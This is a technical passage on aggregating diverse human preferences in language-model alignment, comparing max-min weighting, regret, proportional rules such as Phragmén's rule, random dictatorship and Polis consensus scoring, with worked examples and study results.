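A high loss doesn't always mean that the model serves a group badly, though. Even a perfect model has a loss of 0.67 on a group whose members split 60/40 on every question, compared with 0.20 on a group whose members split 95/5. The method would keep adding weight to the first group, although no model could predict that group's answers any better. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst case can reduce average performance, and offer a setting that balances the two.

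Two studies of opinion-survey data suggest that adaptive weights, which shift gradually between groups, can work better than always training on the lowest group's score. Both use federated training, in which each group keeps its own data and sends only scores to the developer. In *APPA* (2026), training on the lowest score treated groups evenly but matched the worst-off group less well than adaptive weights did. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) found that adaptive weights also served the worst-off group better than a plain average of the groups' scores. A plausible reason is that a rule based only on the lowest score ignores the information about a response in the other groups' scores.

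### Regret instead of reward

Chidambaram and colleagues, whose method for sorting raters into types produces one language model per type, use a different standard to combine those models into a single policy. They minimize the largest regret. A group's regret is the value it would get from the best policy for that group alone, minus the value it actually gets:

$$\min_\pi \max_u \Big[\max_{\pi'} V_u(\pi') - V_u(\pi)\Big]$$

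Chidambaram and colleagues describe this as fundamentally different from maximizing the lowest reward. The two agree in the three-response example, because each group's best response is worth 1, so a low value always means a high regret. They can differ when a group is hard to please. Suppose the minority values A, B and C at only 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3:

| Response | Majority's value | Minority's value | Lowest value | Majority's regret | Minority's regret | Highest regret |
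|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the model must give one response, the max-min rule picks B, which leaves each majority member 0.4 worse off and each minority member 0.1 better off than A would. Min-max regret picks A, because no response would do much for the minority anyway. This spares the majority a large loss for the sake of a group that no available response can satisfy, but it also gives less help to a group with poor options. If the minority rates everything low because the developer's model has never produced a response that suits it, low regret is a weak justification for choosing A.

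Regret also depends on responses that nobody receives. Add a response D, worth 1 to the minority and 0 to the majority. The minority's regret rises to 0.9 under A and 0.8 under B, so the rule now picks B, even though nobody receives D. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a game theory paper, points out that adding or removing an option never changes how max-min ranks the others. A developer using regret therefore has to decide carefully which responses count as possible.

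### Using weights to decide which labels to buy

Weights can also help before training, when a developer can afford to ask people about only some comparisons and will use an AI model's guesses for the rest. These guesses are less accurate for some people than for others, so Ding and colleagues ask whose real answers the developer should buy.

They measure how well the training data represent person $i$ by

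$$U_i(S) = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j \notin S} \mathbb{E}\big(\hat p_{ij} - Y_{ij}\big)^2$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons per person, $S$ is the set of comparisons the developer buys, $\hat p_{ij}$ is the AI's predicted probability that person $i$ prefers the first response in comparison $j$, and $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if she does and 0 otherwise. A bought answer contributes no error. The developer then chooses $S$, within its budget, to maximize

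$$J(S) = \sum_i w_i\, h_\rho\big(U_i(S) + \epsilon\big)$$

The weights $w_i$ can favor a designated group, while $\rho$ favors whoever the data currently represent worst.

The purchasing rule is greedy, meaning that at each step it buys the answer that would raise $J$ the most. If $s_{ij}$ is the expected error in a guess, that gain is roughly

$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M} \times w_i \times (U_i + \epsilon)^{\rho - 1}$$

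With $\rho = -5$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, a given improvement for someone at 0.75 is worth about 1.6 times as much as for someone at 0.85. The developer doesn't know the true answers in advance, so it estimates the errors by comparing the guesses with those of three stronger AI models. Ding and colleagues prove that greedy purchasing is exactly optimal for this estimated objective, though it often goes wrong in other problems. One person's answers don't affect another's score, and each further improvement for the same person is worth the same or less, so an early purchase never has to be undone.

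In the main experiments, the developer bought 20% of the answers, gave double weight to a random tenth of the people, and set $\rho$ to −5. A model trained on the result achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement expected from buying every answer rather than none. The best competing method achieved 50% to 59%.

These percentages describe a difference of only 0.3 to 0.5 points on a 100-point accuracy scale. The training preferences were also synthetic, so "human labels" here means answers from a dataset of invented personas. In a small test, 13 people ranked responses by how well they suited a described persona. They ranked the method's responses about level with those of a model trained on all the answers, though that model took first place more often.

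The weights greatly changed how the budget was spent but had little effect on the finished model. With $\rho = 1$, doubling the designated group's weight sent more than a third of the budget to a tenth of the people, and the accuracy of their training labels rose by 9 to 10 points. In the two datasets where the researchers varied the weights, doing so changed each accuracy measure after training by no more than 0.13 points. Selecting informative comparisons mattered more than which group was favored. However, the designated group was a random tenth of the population, not a cohesive minority, and the weights might matter more for people whose preferences the model can't learn from anyone else.

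### Can a tiny group dictate the result?

Under the max-min rule, a group's size has no effect on its influence. Suppose 10 people out of 10,000 value response B at 0.2 and response D at 0.25, and everyone else values B at 0.6 and D at 0.25. The max-min rule picks D over B, so each of the 10 people gains 0.05 and each of the other 9,990 loses 0.35. Population-weighted Nash welfare, min-max regret, and the welfare function with $\rho = -5$ would all pick B.

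A defender of max-min can reply that a group controls the outcome only while it is worst off, and that this may be right for serious harms. If advice that suits nearly everyone would trigger seizures in a few people, their small number is a poor reason to give it. The rule is harder to defend for tone or style, so a developer could restrict it to severe harms and use a less extreme welfare function elsewhere.

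Max-min training is also sensitive to sampling error, which is largest for small groups. Suppose 20 groups are all equally satisfied, at 0.5, and the developer's estimate for each has a standard error of 0.1. The lowest of the 20 estimates will average about 0.31, and max-min training would favor that group only because its estimate happened to be too low. Requiring a minimum number of raters before a group can count as worst off would limit this problem, but it would leave out the groups that are hardest to recruit.

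### Are the groups' scores comparable?

The scores from separate reward models have no common zero point, unlike the values in the three-response example. Subtracting 10 from all the minority's scores doesn't change the minority's predicted choices, but it makes the minority look worst off whatever the language model does. Max-min training would therefore ignore the majority and produce C.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, describe this problem and normalize each group's scores before combining them:

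$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \tau \log \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\, e^{r(x,y')/\tau}$$

Adding a constant to a group's scores now has no effect. With these normalized scores, Wang and colleagues show that the max-min policy can be built from models already trained for each group, without further reinforcement learning. For each response, the policy raises each group model's probability to a power and multiplies the results. The powers add up to 1, and a search over them finds the max-min solution. In the three-response example with $\tau = 0.1$ and equal starting probabilities, both powers are one half, and the combined model gives B 58% of the time and A and C 21% each. The majority's model would give A 98% of the time, but the minority's would almost never give it, so multiplying their probabilities makes A less likely.

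This normalization corrects the starting point of a group's scores, but not their spread. Suppose minority raters chose so consistently that their fitted scores were 0, 6 and 10 instead of 0, 0.6 and 1. Response C would then have the highest minimum. These raters might be more consistent because they feel more strongly, but they might also have been more careful or had an easier task. Other researchers divide each group's scores by their standard deviation, which treats every group as caring equally and so removes any real difference in intensity. Spread doesn't affect Nash welfare, which ranks policies the same way even if all of a group's values are multiplied by ten. But it requires a zero point for each group, which comparisons don't provide.

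### Who draws the groups?

When groups have equal weight, the result can depend on how a developer divides raters into groups. In the three-response example, weighting the majority and minority equally selects B. If the developer splits the majority into urban and rural raters with identical values, the minority's weight falls from a half to a third, and the average selects A. If the developer splits the minority instead, the minority's combined weight rises to two thirds, and the average selects C.

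Splitting a group whose members all hold the same values doesn't affect the max-min rule's choice, but merging groups does. If the developer divides raters by region and every region is 80% majority and 20% minority, A's average value is 0.8 in each region. The max-min rule then picks A, and the regional averages don't show that a fifth of the people in each region get no value from it.

Researchers often have no principled way to separate majority from minority raters. Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025), in *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, studied ratings of emotional-support conversations and acknowledged that no accepted rule exists. They counted users as the majority if more than 60% of their scores were high, which left 18.6% of conversations in the minority. A minority defined this way consists of less satisfied users,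 who may have little else in common.

Most people also belong to several groups. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) note that treating every combination of $K$ groups separately could create $2^K$ categories, or 1,024 for ten groups. They prove that one policy can satisfy a performance guarantee for all the overlapping groups together if it is allowed to give different users different responses. The number of comparisons needed grows slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share. A guarantee for a 1% group takes about 20 times as many comparisons as one for a 20% group. The developer still has to name the groups in advance.

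A developer could publish the groups it considered and report whether the selected response changes under other reasonable ways of dividing people into groups. If the response changes, the result depends on the choice of groups as well as on the ratings.

### Exaggeration and false membership

Weighting groups by need gives raters a reason to appear worse off than they are. Suppose the majority in the three-response example makes its scores look half as large, at 0.5, 0.3 and 0. A max-min policy that can mix responses would then give A 37.5% of the time and B 62.5%. The majority's true average value would rise from 0.6 to 0.75, and the minority's would fall from 0.6 to 0.375. Majority raters could do this by choosing less consistently, which shrinks the gaps between their fitted scores.

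A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a better result for herself by misreporting her preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof, and neither is a method that maximizes the sum of raters' values. For the second method, they construct a case in which a single dishonest rater makes the final policy almost worthless on average. She exaggerates how much she cares about a feature that actually matters to nobody, which pulls the policy away from what the other raters want.

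Requiring strategyproofness can also greatly reduce the average value raters receive. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with $k$ raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible average value, even with unlimited data. With ten raters, that is 10%. The proof uses a classic result that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must always follow one particular voter, choose between two options fixed in advance, or select one of these procedures by lot. Following one voter can fail everyone else, and both fixed options may be bad.

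The theorem concerns the worst case, and the researchers propose a method that does better under stronger assumptions. It fits a reward model to each rater, takes the median of the raters' weights on each feature, and accounts for uncertainty by using the least favorable plausible values. A rater's possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater. One part of the bound on the method's error grows with the number of raters, so doubling the number of raters requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep that part constant. The method also assumes that a policy can adjust every feature independently, which is unrealistic for text because, for example, longer answers usually contain more detail.

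Taking the median of each weight is a risky remedy for a cohesive minority because a united majority wins every dispute, as in Feffer and colleagues' model. The median resists manipulation because it is unaffected by how far away a dissenter's view lies, but this also shuts out a sincere minority.

False claims of membership are a more practical risk, because they require no knowledge of other people's preferences. Suppose a developer has 800 majority and 200 minority raters and gives the two groups equal weight, which selects B. If 50 of the majority raters claim to belong to the minority, they make up a fifth of that group, and its average value for A rises from 0 to 0.2. A and B then tie, and one more false claim makes A win. The max-min rule is harder to manipulate this way, because 300 majority raters would have to switch before A tied with B.

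Group membership is hard to check for traits such as religion, sexuality or disability, because asking for proof would drive away many real members. A community organization that recruits the raters can vouch for them without giving the developer their names. The developer can also avoid advertising that a group's answers carry extra weight, but this means hiding a rule that the people affected have good reason to want to see.

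## Giving each group a proportional share of outcomes

Weighting requires a developer to choose how much each group counts. Proportional share is a simpler standard. If 60% of raters want one thing and 40% want another, about 60% of the model's responses should follow the first preference and about 40% the second. Many countries distribute seats in parliament on the same principle.

### Why winning each prompt means winning them all

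Dominik Peters, in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a group of raters of whom 60% strongly dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them. A developer has them all rank the same responses and combines their rankings separately for each prompt. Responses without emojis win every prompt by 60 to 40, so they come first in all of the combined rankings, although only 60% of the raters prefer them.

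Giving the groups fixed weights doesn't solve this problem. The opponents still win every prompt if each emoji fan counts less than 1.5 times as much as an opponent, and the fans win every prompt if each counts for more.

Peters's remedy is to treat the prompts as a series of linked decisions and track each rater's votes across them, so that the method can favor people who have lost often. This gives a cohesive minority a real prospect of winning later votes, which Coyne assumes in defending majority rule.

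### Justified representation

The mathematics comes from committee elections in which voters approve as many candidates as they like. Giving the seats to the candidates with the most approvals can leave nearly half the voters without a representative. If 51% of voters approve one full slate and 49% approve another, the first slate wins every seat.

Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, defined a minimum standard that rules this out. With $n$ voters and $k$ seats, a group has a claim to representation if it meets two conditions:

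- It contains at least $n/k$ voters.
- Its members all approve at least one candidate in common.

A committee provides justified representation if it meets a requirement for every group of voters that is large enough to deserve a seat and whose members all approve the same candidate. At least one member of each such group must approve someone who won a seat. With ten voters and five seats, a group needs at least two people. The size condition limits how many groups can make a claim, and the agreement condition ensures that a single seat could satisfy everyone in the group. Aziz and colleagues proved that a suitable committee always exists and that a computer can find one quickly.

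The standard covers every set of voters who meet the two conditions, so nobody has to decide in advance which groups count. But it guarantees only one representative, even to a group large enough to deserve several, so the same paper defined a stronger version for larger groups.

### Phragmén's rule over five prompts

Phragmén's rule, first proposed in 1894 for Swedish parliamentary elections, can handle a series of decisions. Each decision creates one unit of "load", which the supporters of the winning response share. The rule picks the response whose supporters would end up with the lowest load, so people who have won often become harder to satisfy again. If $x_i$ is rater $i$'s load so far, response $c$ would raise its supporters' load to

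$$s_c = \min_{S}\; \frac{1+\sum_{i\in S} x_i}{|S|}$$

where $S$ can be any set of raters who approve $c$. Taking the minimum lets the new load fall on the supporters who carry the least.

Suppose six raters want no emojis and four want them. Raters in the same group always have equal loads, so when a group wins, each member's load rises by 1/6 in the group of six or 1/4 in the group of four.

| Prompt | Opponents' load if they win | Fans' load if they win | Winner | Each opponent's load afterward | Each fan's load afterward |
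|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.25 | No emojis | 0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | Emojis | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | No emojis | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie, broken for no emojis | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | Emojis | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The opponents win three prompts and the fans win two. Breaking the tie the other way would swap the winners of the last two prompts and leave the split unchanged. After the fifth prompt everyone carries the same load, so the pattern repeats.

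### What the rule guarantees

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) proves a guarantee for this rule. Suppose a group has at least $\ell n/k$ members, who all approve some common response in each of $k$ rounds. Then in at least $\ell$ rounds, somebody in the group approves the winning response. The four emoji fans agree on all five prompts, so they are owed $4 \times 5/10 = 2$ wins. They would still be owed two if there were ten prompts and they agreed on only five.

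The same example shows how the proof works. Suppose the fans won only one prompt. Their total load would be at most 1, so another win could never have raised their loads above $(1+1)/4 = 0.5$ each. The rule would therefore never have chosen an emoji-free response that pushed the six opponents' loads above 0.5 each, or 3 in total. But the opponents would have won four prompts, for a total load of 4, which is a contradiction.

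The guarantee covers the group as a whole, so individual members can do worse. In one of the paper's examples, two voters who agree in all eight rounds are together owed four wins. Two decisions that only the first voter approves and two that only the second approves can satisfy this, even though each voter gets only two wins. Chandak and colleagues also consider a stricter standard, which Phragmén's rule can violate. It requires at least one member to personally approve $\ell$ of the decisions.

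Proportional approval voting, proposed in 1895, meets the stricter standard. It considers all the decisions together and chooses the series with the most points, where a rater who approves $U$ of the decisions contributes $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1U$ points. In the emoji case, giving the opponents three decisions and the other side two scores 17 points, while giving the opponents all five scores 13.7. The rule requires all the votes in advance, which a developer with a finished dataset already has. Finding the best series is computationally hard in general, but a faster search that improves one decision at a time still meets the standard.

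No proportional rule of this kind is strategyproof. Under Phragmén's rule, for example, a rater can gain by withholding approval from a popular response that will win without her, because this keeps her load low for later prompts.

### The Moral Machine experiment

Chandak and colleagues tested these rules on answers to Moral Machine, the project about whom a self-driving car should spare. For each of the 197 countries with more than 100 answers, they trained a model of that country's preferences, then let the models vote on 100 new dilemmas. For comparison, they trained one combined model on 100 answers from each country.

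The combined model made the same choice as a simple count of the countries' votes in 84% of the dilemmas, and it matched the proportional rules less often. Training on equal amounts of data from every country therefore did not blend their views in proportion. The proportional rules spread approved decisions more equally among countries, and the country at the 25th percentile did better under them than under the vote count or the combined model.

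Countries mostly agreed on random dilemmas, so the researchers chose ones that provoked strong disagreement. The gain on ordinary cases would be smaller. Each country had one vote regardless of its population, so the experiment shows proportionality among countries rather than people.

### How the minority's share can disappear in training

Phragmén's rule requires each rater's opinion of every prompt, but a paid rater sees only a small fraction of the prompts. The Moral Machine experiment addressed this problem by training models to predict people's votes. A developer could do the same for raters, though some of the predicted votes would be wrong.

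A second problem is that training can undo the proportionality of the vote. Suppose the developer trains a single reward model on decisions that favor emojis 40% of the time. If nothing in the prompts indicates which decisions the emoji fans won, the reward model learns a 60/40 preference against emojis. A weak drift penalty then has the same effect as it does with pooled ratings. With a penalty of 0.1, a model that starts out equally likely to use emojis or not ends up using them only 1.7% of the time.

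*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), notes that a reward model with good aggregation properties need not produce a policy with the same properties. Peters likewise asks whether proportionality might be lost during training. A developer could make the split of outcomes between groups depend on something visible in the prompt, such as whether the user writes casually, so that the model has a pattern to learn.

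### A fixed scoring rule that is proportional over time

A single scoring rule can be proportional if the groups' preference vectors are known. Feffer and colleagues found that the ordinary average of these vectors favors the majority. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, replace it with the angular mean, the vector that minimizes the share-weighted sum of squared angles to the groups' vectors:

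$$\theta_{\text{ang}} = \arg\min_\theta \sum_u \eta_u\, \angle(\theta, \theta_u)^2$$

If the vectors of two groups are separated by an angle $f$ and the minority has share $a$, the minimum lies at an angle of $af$ from the majority's vector, so the minority wins exactly a fraction $a$ of disputes. For example, a 30% minority at 120 degrees from the majority wins 30% of disputes, compared with 21% under the ordinary average.

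Baharav and colleagues prove that with the angular mean, for any number of groups, each group agrees with at least its population share of the pairwise rankings over time, if the items being ranked vary equally in all directions. This is a weak requirement unless groups are nearly opposed, because most groups agree on many pairs anyway. When two groups' preferences are 170 degrees apart, a 20% minority agrees with 7% of the rankings from the ordinary average and 24% of those from the angular mean.

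In the kidney allocation, food donation and Moral Machine datasets, people's preferences were so similar that every rule passed the paper's tests. The angular mean did substantially better only after the researchers selected data with more disagreement. This rule could suit a developer who combines several groups' rubric weights, but it doesn't apply directly to reward models whose features nobody can name.

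### Random dictatorship

The simplest proportional method is to pick one rater at random and give that person's favorite response, which social choice theorists call random dictatorship. In the three-response example, it gives A 80% of the time and C 20%. Nobody gains by lying, because a rater's answer matters only when she is picked, and then she gets the response she named.

A developer doesn't have to run an actual lottery, since language models already choose their responses partly at random. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single model can give every rater the same average benefit as the lottery, exactly or as closely as desired. The proof assumes that each rater's values are a weighted sum of known features and that the developer knows what users will ask.

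They also show that pooled training can already behave similarly. If the training prompts resemble users' prompts, and the model chooses between two responses with the probabilities the reward model predicts, its average effect is the same as following a randomly sampled rater on each prompt. In the earlier 70/30 example, this happened with a drift penalty of 1 but not with a weaker one.

The lottery doesn't account for how much people care. In the college chatbot example, a chatbot using the lottery would mention the Pell Grant in 20% of answers, for an average value of 0.47. Mentioning it every time would give 0.60. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this loss has no limit in the worst case, when a small group cares a great deal and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite.

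They found no such extreme case in four real datasets, where the lottery's average fell only a limited amount short of the best possible. For one of these datasets, Community Alignment, they modeled the preferences of 2,387 raters. Both the lottery and pooled training left some of those raters worse off than a coin flip between the two responses would have.

### Estimating shares from pairwise comparisons

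Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, look for a method close to random dictatorship that needs only anonymous comparisons. They start with a near-tie in which 50.1% of raters prefer the first of two responses. RLHF without a drift penalty and Nash learning both give the first response every time. If a few raters change their minds and the figure falls to 49.9%, both methods give the second response every time. A small sampling error or a small group of dishonest raters could cause the same change.

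They propose two requirements, or axioms, to avoid this. Let $w_k$ be the share of raters whose favorite is response $k$, and $\pi(k)$ the probability that the model gives that response.

- **Population-proportional alignment** requires $\pi(k) \ge \alpha w_k$ for every response, where $\alpha$ is above 0 and may depend on the population. If $\alpha = 1$, each response appears exactly as often as raters name it their favorite.
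- **Population-bounded manipulability** limits what a group can gain by lying. However its members misreport their preferences, their favorite's probability can't exceed $\gamma_1 w_k + \gamma_2$, where $\gamma_1$ is positive and the two constants add up to 1. A group can then make its favorite certain only if it includes everyone.

Random dictatorship meets both requirements perfectly, but anonymous comparisons don't contain enough information to carry it out. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. The comparisons are identical, but random dictatorship should choose between A and C with equal probability in the first case and between B and C in the second.

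The comparisons do set an upper limit on each response's share of favorites. Anyone whose favorite is $k$ must prefer it to every rival, including the strongest one, so the share can't exceed

$$u_k = \min_{j \ne k} P(k \succ j)$$

Kim and colleagues give each response a probability proportional to this limit:

$$\pi(k) = \frac{u_k}{\sum_j u_j}$$

In the three-response example, A wins 80% of comparisons with each rival, so its limit is 0.8. B and C each win 20% of comparisons with A, so their limits are 0.2. The model divides each limit by the sum of all three, 1.2, and so gives A 67% of the time and B and C 17% each. A and C each get five sixths of their exact shares, and B gets some probability even though it is nobody's favorite. With only two responses, the method recovers the shares exactly.

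The manipulation bound for this method is

$$\pi'(k) \le \frac{u_k}{u_k + 1 - w_k} \le \frac{w_k+1}{2}$$

where $\pi'(k)$ is the probability after the group lies. The looser limit on the right would let a 20% group push its favorite to 60%, but the tighter one gives only 20% for the minority in the example. The majority can raise A from 67% to its limit of 80% by pretending to prefer C to B. This increases its average value from 0.77 to 0.80 and lowers the minority's from 0.27 to 0.20. The axiom restricts dishonest gains but doesn't remove them, and it considers only how often a group gets its favorite.

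### The trade-off with the majority winner

A response that beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote is called a Condorcet winner, and many voting theorists think it should always win. No method can both always choose the Condorcet winner and be proportional. In the three-response example, A is the Condorcet winner, and if it were chosen every time, the minority's favorite would never be chosen.

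Kim and colleagues let the developer choose a point in between by multiplying each $u_k$ by $e^{b u_k}$ before dividing by the total, where $b$ is the paper's $\beta$. With $b=0$, the method is unchanged. With $b=5$, A's probability in the example rises from 67% to 98%, and a very large $b$ makes the Condorcet winner certain to be chosen.

The method was tested on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. The proportionality score was the lowest ratio, across movies, of a movie's probability of being recommended to the share of people whose favorite it was. The proportional setting scored 0.49, while RLHF and Nash learning both scored 0. Recommendations from the proportional setting beat a randomly chosen movie 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for Nash learning. When a group strategically misreported its preferences, the probability of its favorite rose by about 6 percentage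 points under RLHF and by less than 0.1 points under the new method with $b=1$.

They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model. One task used 1,000 simulated raters' preferences among ten colors. The others used 52,000 general prompts, and GPT-4.1 chose between responses on behalf of groups that differed in expertise or preferred style. The table compares the proportional setting with direct preference optimization (DPO).

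| Task | Wins against the original model, proportional | Wins against the original model, DPO | Proportionality, proportional | Proportionality, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | 62% | 86% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Expertise | 76% | 77% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Style | 84% | 85% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The method clearly improved proportionality for style but barely improved it for expertise. On the color task, it gave the worst-represented color only 9% of its proper share and won much less often. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because, with ten possible responses, no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than a fifth of its share in every population. The expertise and style scores are also noisier because GPT-4.1 sorted the trained models' answers into groups.

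### Sets of reward models that match the raters' split

A developer can also preserve disagreement by training several reward models instead of one. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls a weighted set of reward models pairwise calibrated if, for every two responses, the models split by weight in the same proportions as the raters. If 60% of raters prefer the first response, models with 60% of the total weight should score it higher. In the three-response example, two models are enough. One has weight 0.8 and ranks the responses A, B, C, and the other has weight 0.2 and ranks them C, B, A.

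A set's calibration error is the squared difference between the two proportions, averaged over all comparisons. An average error of $\varepsilon$ provably requires only on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ models, however many raters there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even for a single prompt, so the method builds an approximate one in steps. The first reward model learns from the raters' vote fractions, and each later one learns from the errors that remain. After each step, the method readjusts the weights of all the models.

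They trained eight reward models on each of four datasets, three with human raters and one with AI-generated scores. On new prompts, sets of two to four models already matched the votes better than any single model that always picks the majority's choice could. This is a low benchmark, because a model that only picks one response from each pair cannot represent a 60/40 split. An ordinary reward model can express that split as a probability.

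The method requires no information about who the raters are, but the reward models it produces may not correspond to real groups. In the earlier case of two populations with identical comparisons, a set of reward models built for people who favor A or C could consist of one model that favors B and one that favors C. The set would be perfectly calibrated even though neither model favors A.

Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove extreme reward models and keep the set approximately calibrated. A reward model counts as extreme if it disagrees with randomly chosen raters much more often than the best available model does. Removing such models could exclude a cohesive minority. If the 20% oppose the 80% on every pair, the minority's reward model disagrees with a random rater 80% of the time, and the majority's does so 20% of the time. A cutoff at three times the lowest rate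 would remove the minority's model, yet the average squared error would be only 0.04.

To deploy the set, a developer would train one language model per reward model and pick among them according to the weight given to each reward model. Halpern and colleagues didn't train these language models. They had the original language model write 100 responses to each of 50 prompts and checked that the reward models ranked the responses differently.

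Of these studies, only Kim and colleagues' fine-tuned a language model with a proportional method, and the preferences it used were simulated or came from GPT-4.1. So none of the studies measured what each group receives when a language model is trained on real people's comparisons with a proportional rule.

### When proportional share is the wrong aim

Even a perfectly proportional model can serve a minority badly. The table gives each group's average value in the three-response example.

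| Method | A | B | C | Majority's value | Minority's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the majority's favorite | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Random dictatorship | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Kim and colleagues' method, $b=0$ | 67% | 17% | 17% | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Always the compromise | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The lottery between A and C gives the minority 0.2, while the compromise B would give it 0.6, so the max-min rule selects B. The majority has some reason to object, since it would lose 0.2. But if the groups were equal in size, both would be better off with B, which would give each 0.6 instead of the lottery's 0.5. Random dictatorship doesn't account for this shared gain because it uses only people's favorites.

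Phragmén's rule can select B if the developer asks raters to mark every response they consider acceptable. Suppose the majority approves A and B, and the minority approves B and C. All ten raters can then share the load of B, so it wins every prompt. If raters approve only their favorites, the same rule selects A for four of every five prompts and C for the other.

Proportional share also works better for people who use a model repeatedly. Someone who chats with it every day will see both styles and may accept the mixture as fair. But a minority family that asks for help with one funeral gets only one answer, which has an 80% chance of following the majority's customs. Unless the model knows what a user wants, the mixture satisfies fewer people on average. In the emoji case, a random user gets their preferred style $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time, compared with 60% if the model always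 uses the majority's style.

Proportionality is the wrong rule when some raters have made a factual error. In the earlier case of the misread medication label, a proportional model would give the wrong dose in 30% of its answers. Peters acknowledges that raters' preferences mix judgments of quality with taste, and that nobody has settled what proportionality should mean for such preferences. A developer could use separate raters and questions for quality and for taste, as Coyne recommends, and apply a proportional rule only to taste.

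The rule is also doubtful when a minority's preferred output could hurt someone. If a fifth of raters prefer responses that encourage extreme fasting, a proportional model would encourage it in one answer out of five, including some answers to people with eating disorders. Halpern and colleagues accept that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested or sensitive questions.

A developer could screen out dangerous responses first and divide only the rest proportionally among groups. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe another safeguard, which maximizes average value while keeping each rater's own value from falling below a chosen floor. In their calculations on Community Alignment, this protected the raters who would otherwise have been harmed but lowered the average somewhat. The floor protects only people whose preferences the developer has recorded, so it would not protect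 an affected community with no raters.

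## Seeking outputs every group accepts, or giving groups separate models

Proportional rules divide a model's outputs among groups that want different things. A developer can instead look for outputs that every group accepts, or give each group its own version of the model. Separate versions matter most where the groups' views don't overlap, since outputs they all accept are harder to find there.

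### Scoring agreement across groups

Organizers in Taiwan used Polis, an open-source platform for public consultation, in a debate about regulating Uber. Participants see short statements one at a time, vote agree, disagree or pass on each, and can add statements for others to vote on. The software sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote, then looks for statements that all the groups support.

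Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, give the formula for this score, which they call group-aware consensus. Let $A_g(s)$ be the number of people in group $g$ who agree with statement $s$, and $N_g(s)$ the number who voted on it, including those who passed. Then

$$C(s) = \prod_g \frac{1 + A_g(s)}{2 + N_g(s)}$$

Each factor estimates the chance that a member of the group would agree. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody in the group has voted, and they affect it less as the group casts more votes.

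In this example, 80 voters belong to a majority and 20 to a minority.

| Statement | Majority support | Minority support | Support among all voters | Product of the two rates | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 65% | 60% | 64% | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Statement 1 wins a simple vote count, but statement 2 has almost twice the Polis score. Each group contributes one factor to the score whatever its size, so the 20 minority voters have about as much influence as the other 80. In the three-response example, if the groups' values were their approval rates, the product would be 0.36 for B and zero for both A and C.

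A high score doesn't guarantee majority support within every group. A statement with 95% support in the majority and 45% in the minority scores 0.43 (0.95 × 0.45) and ranks above statement 2, although most of the minority doesn't support it. A developer who wants to rule this out can rank statements by their lowest support in any group, as the max-min rule would. Missing votes can also raise a statement's score. If nobody in the minority had voted on statement 1, it would have scored 0.45 instead of 0.20.

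### Which groups the software finds

This protection covers only the groups that Polis identifies. The software places participants on a two-dimensional map of their votes, tries dividing them into two, three, four or five clusters, and keeps the number that separates them best. A small community that differs from everyone else on only a few statements will probably not get its own cluster.

*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) studied 119 Polis conversations. About 75% of those with a recorded number of groups had just two. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually upward.

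Gelauff doesn't claim that the new groupings are more accurate, but the number of groups can change which statement wins. If the software split the minority in the example into two groups with identical views, the product would fall to 0.19 for the 95%/45% statement and to 0.23 for statement 2, putting statement 2 ahead.

Polis also influences which statements get votes. Under the formula it has used most of the time since 2018, a statement that ten people have all agreed with gets 121 times the priority of one that ten people have all disagreed with, other things being equal. A minority's proposal that meets early disagreement may therefore reach few of the people who would support it. Gelauff also cites a randomized trial in which people felt better represented by a summary based on social choice methods than by Polis's summary.

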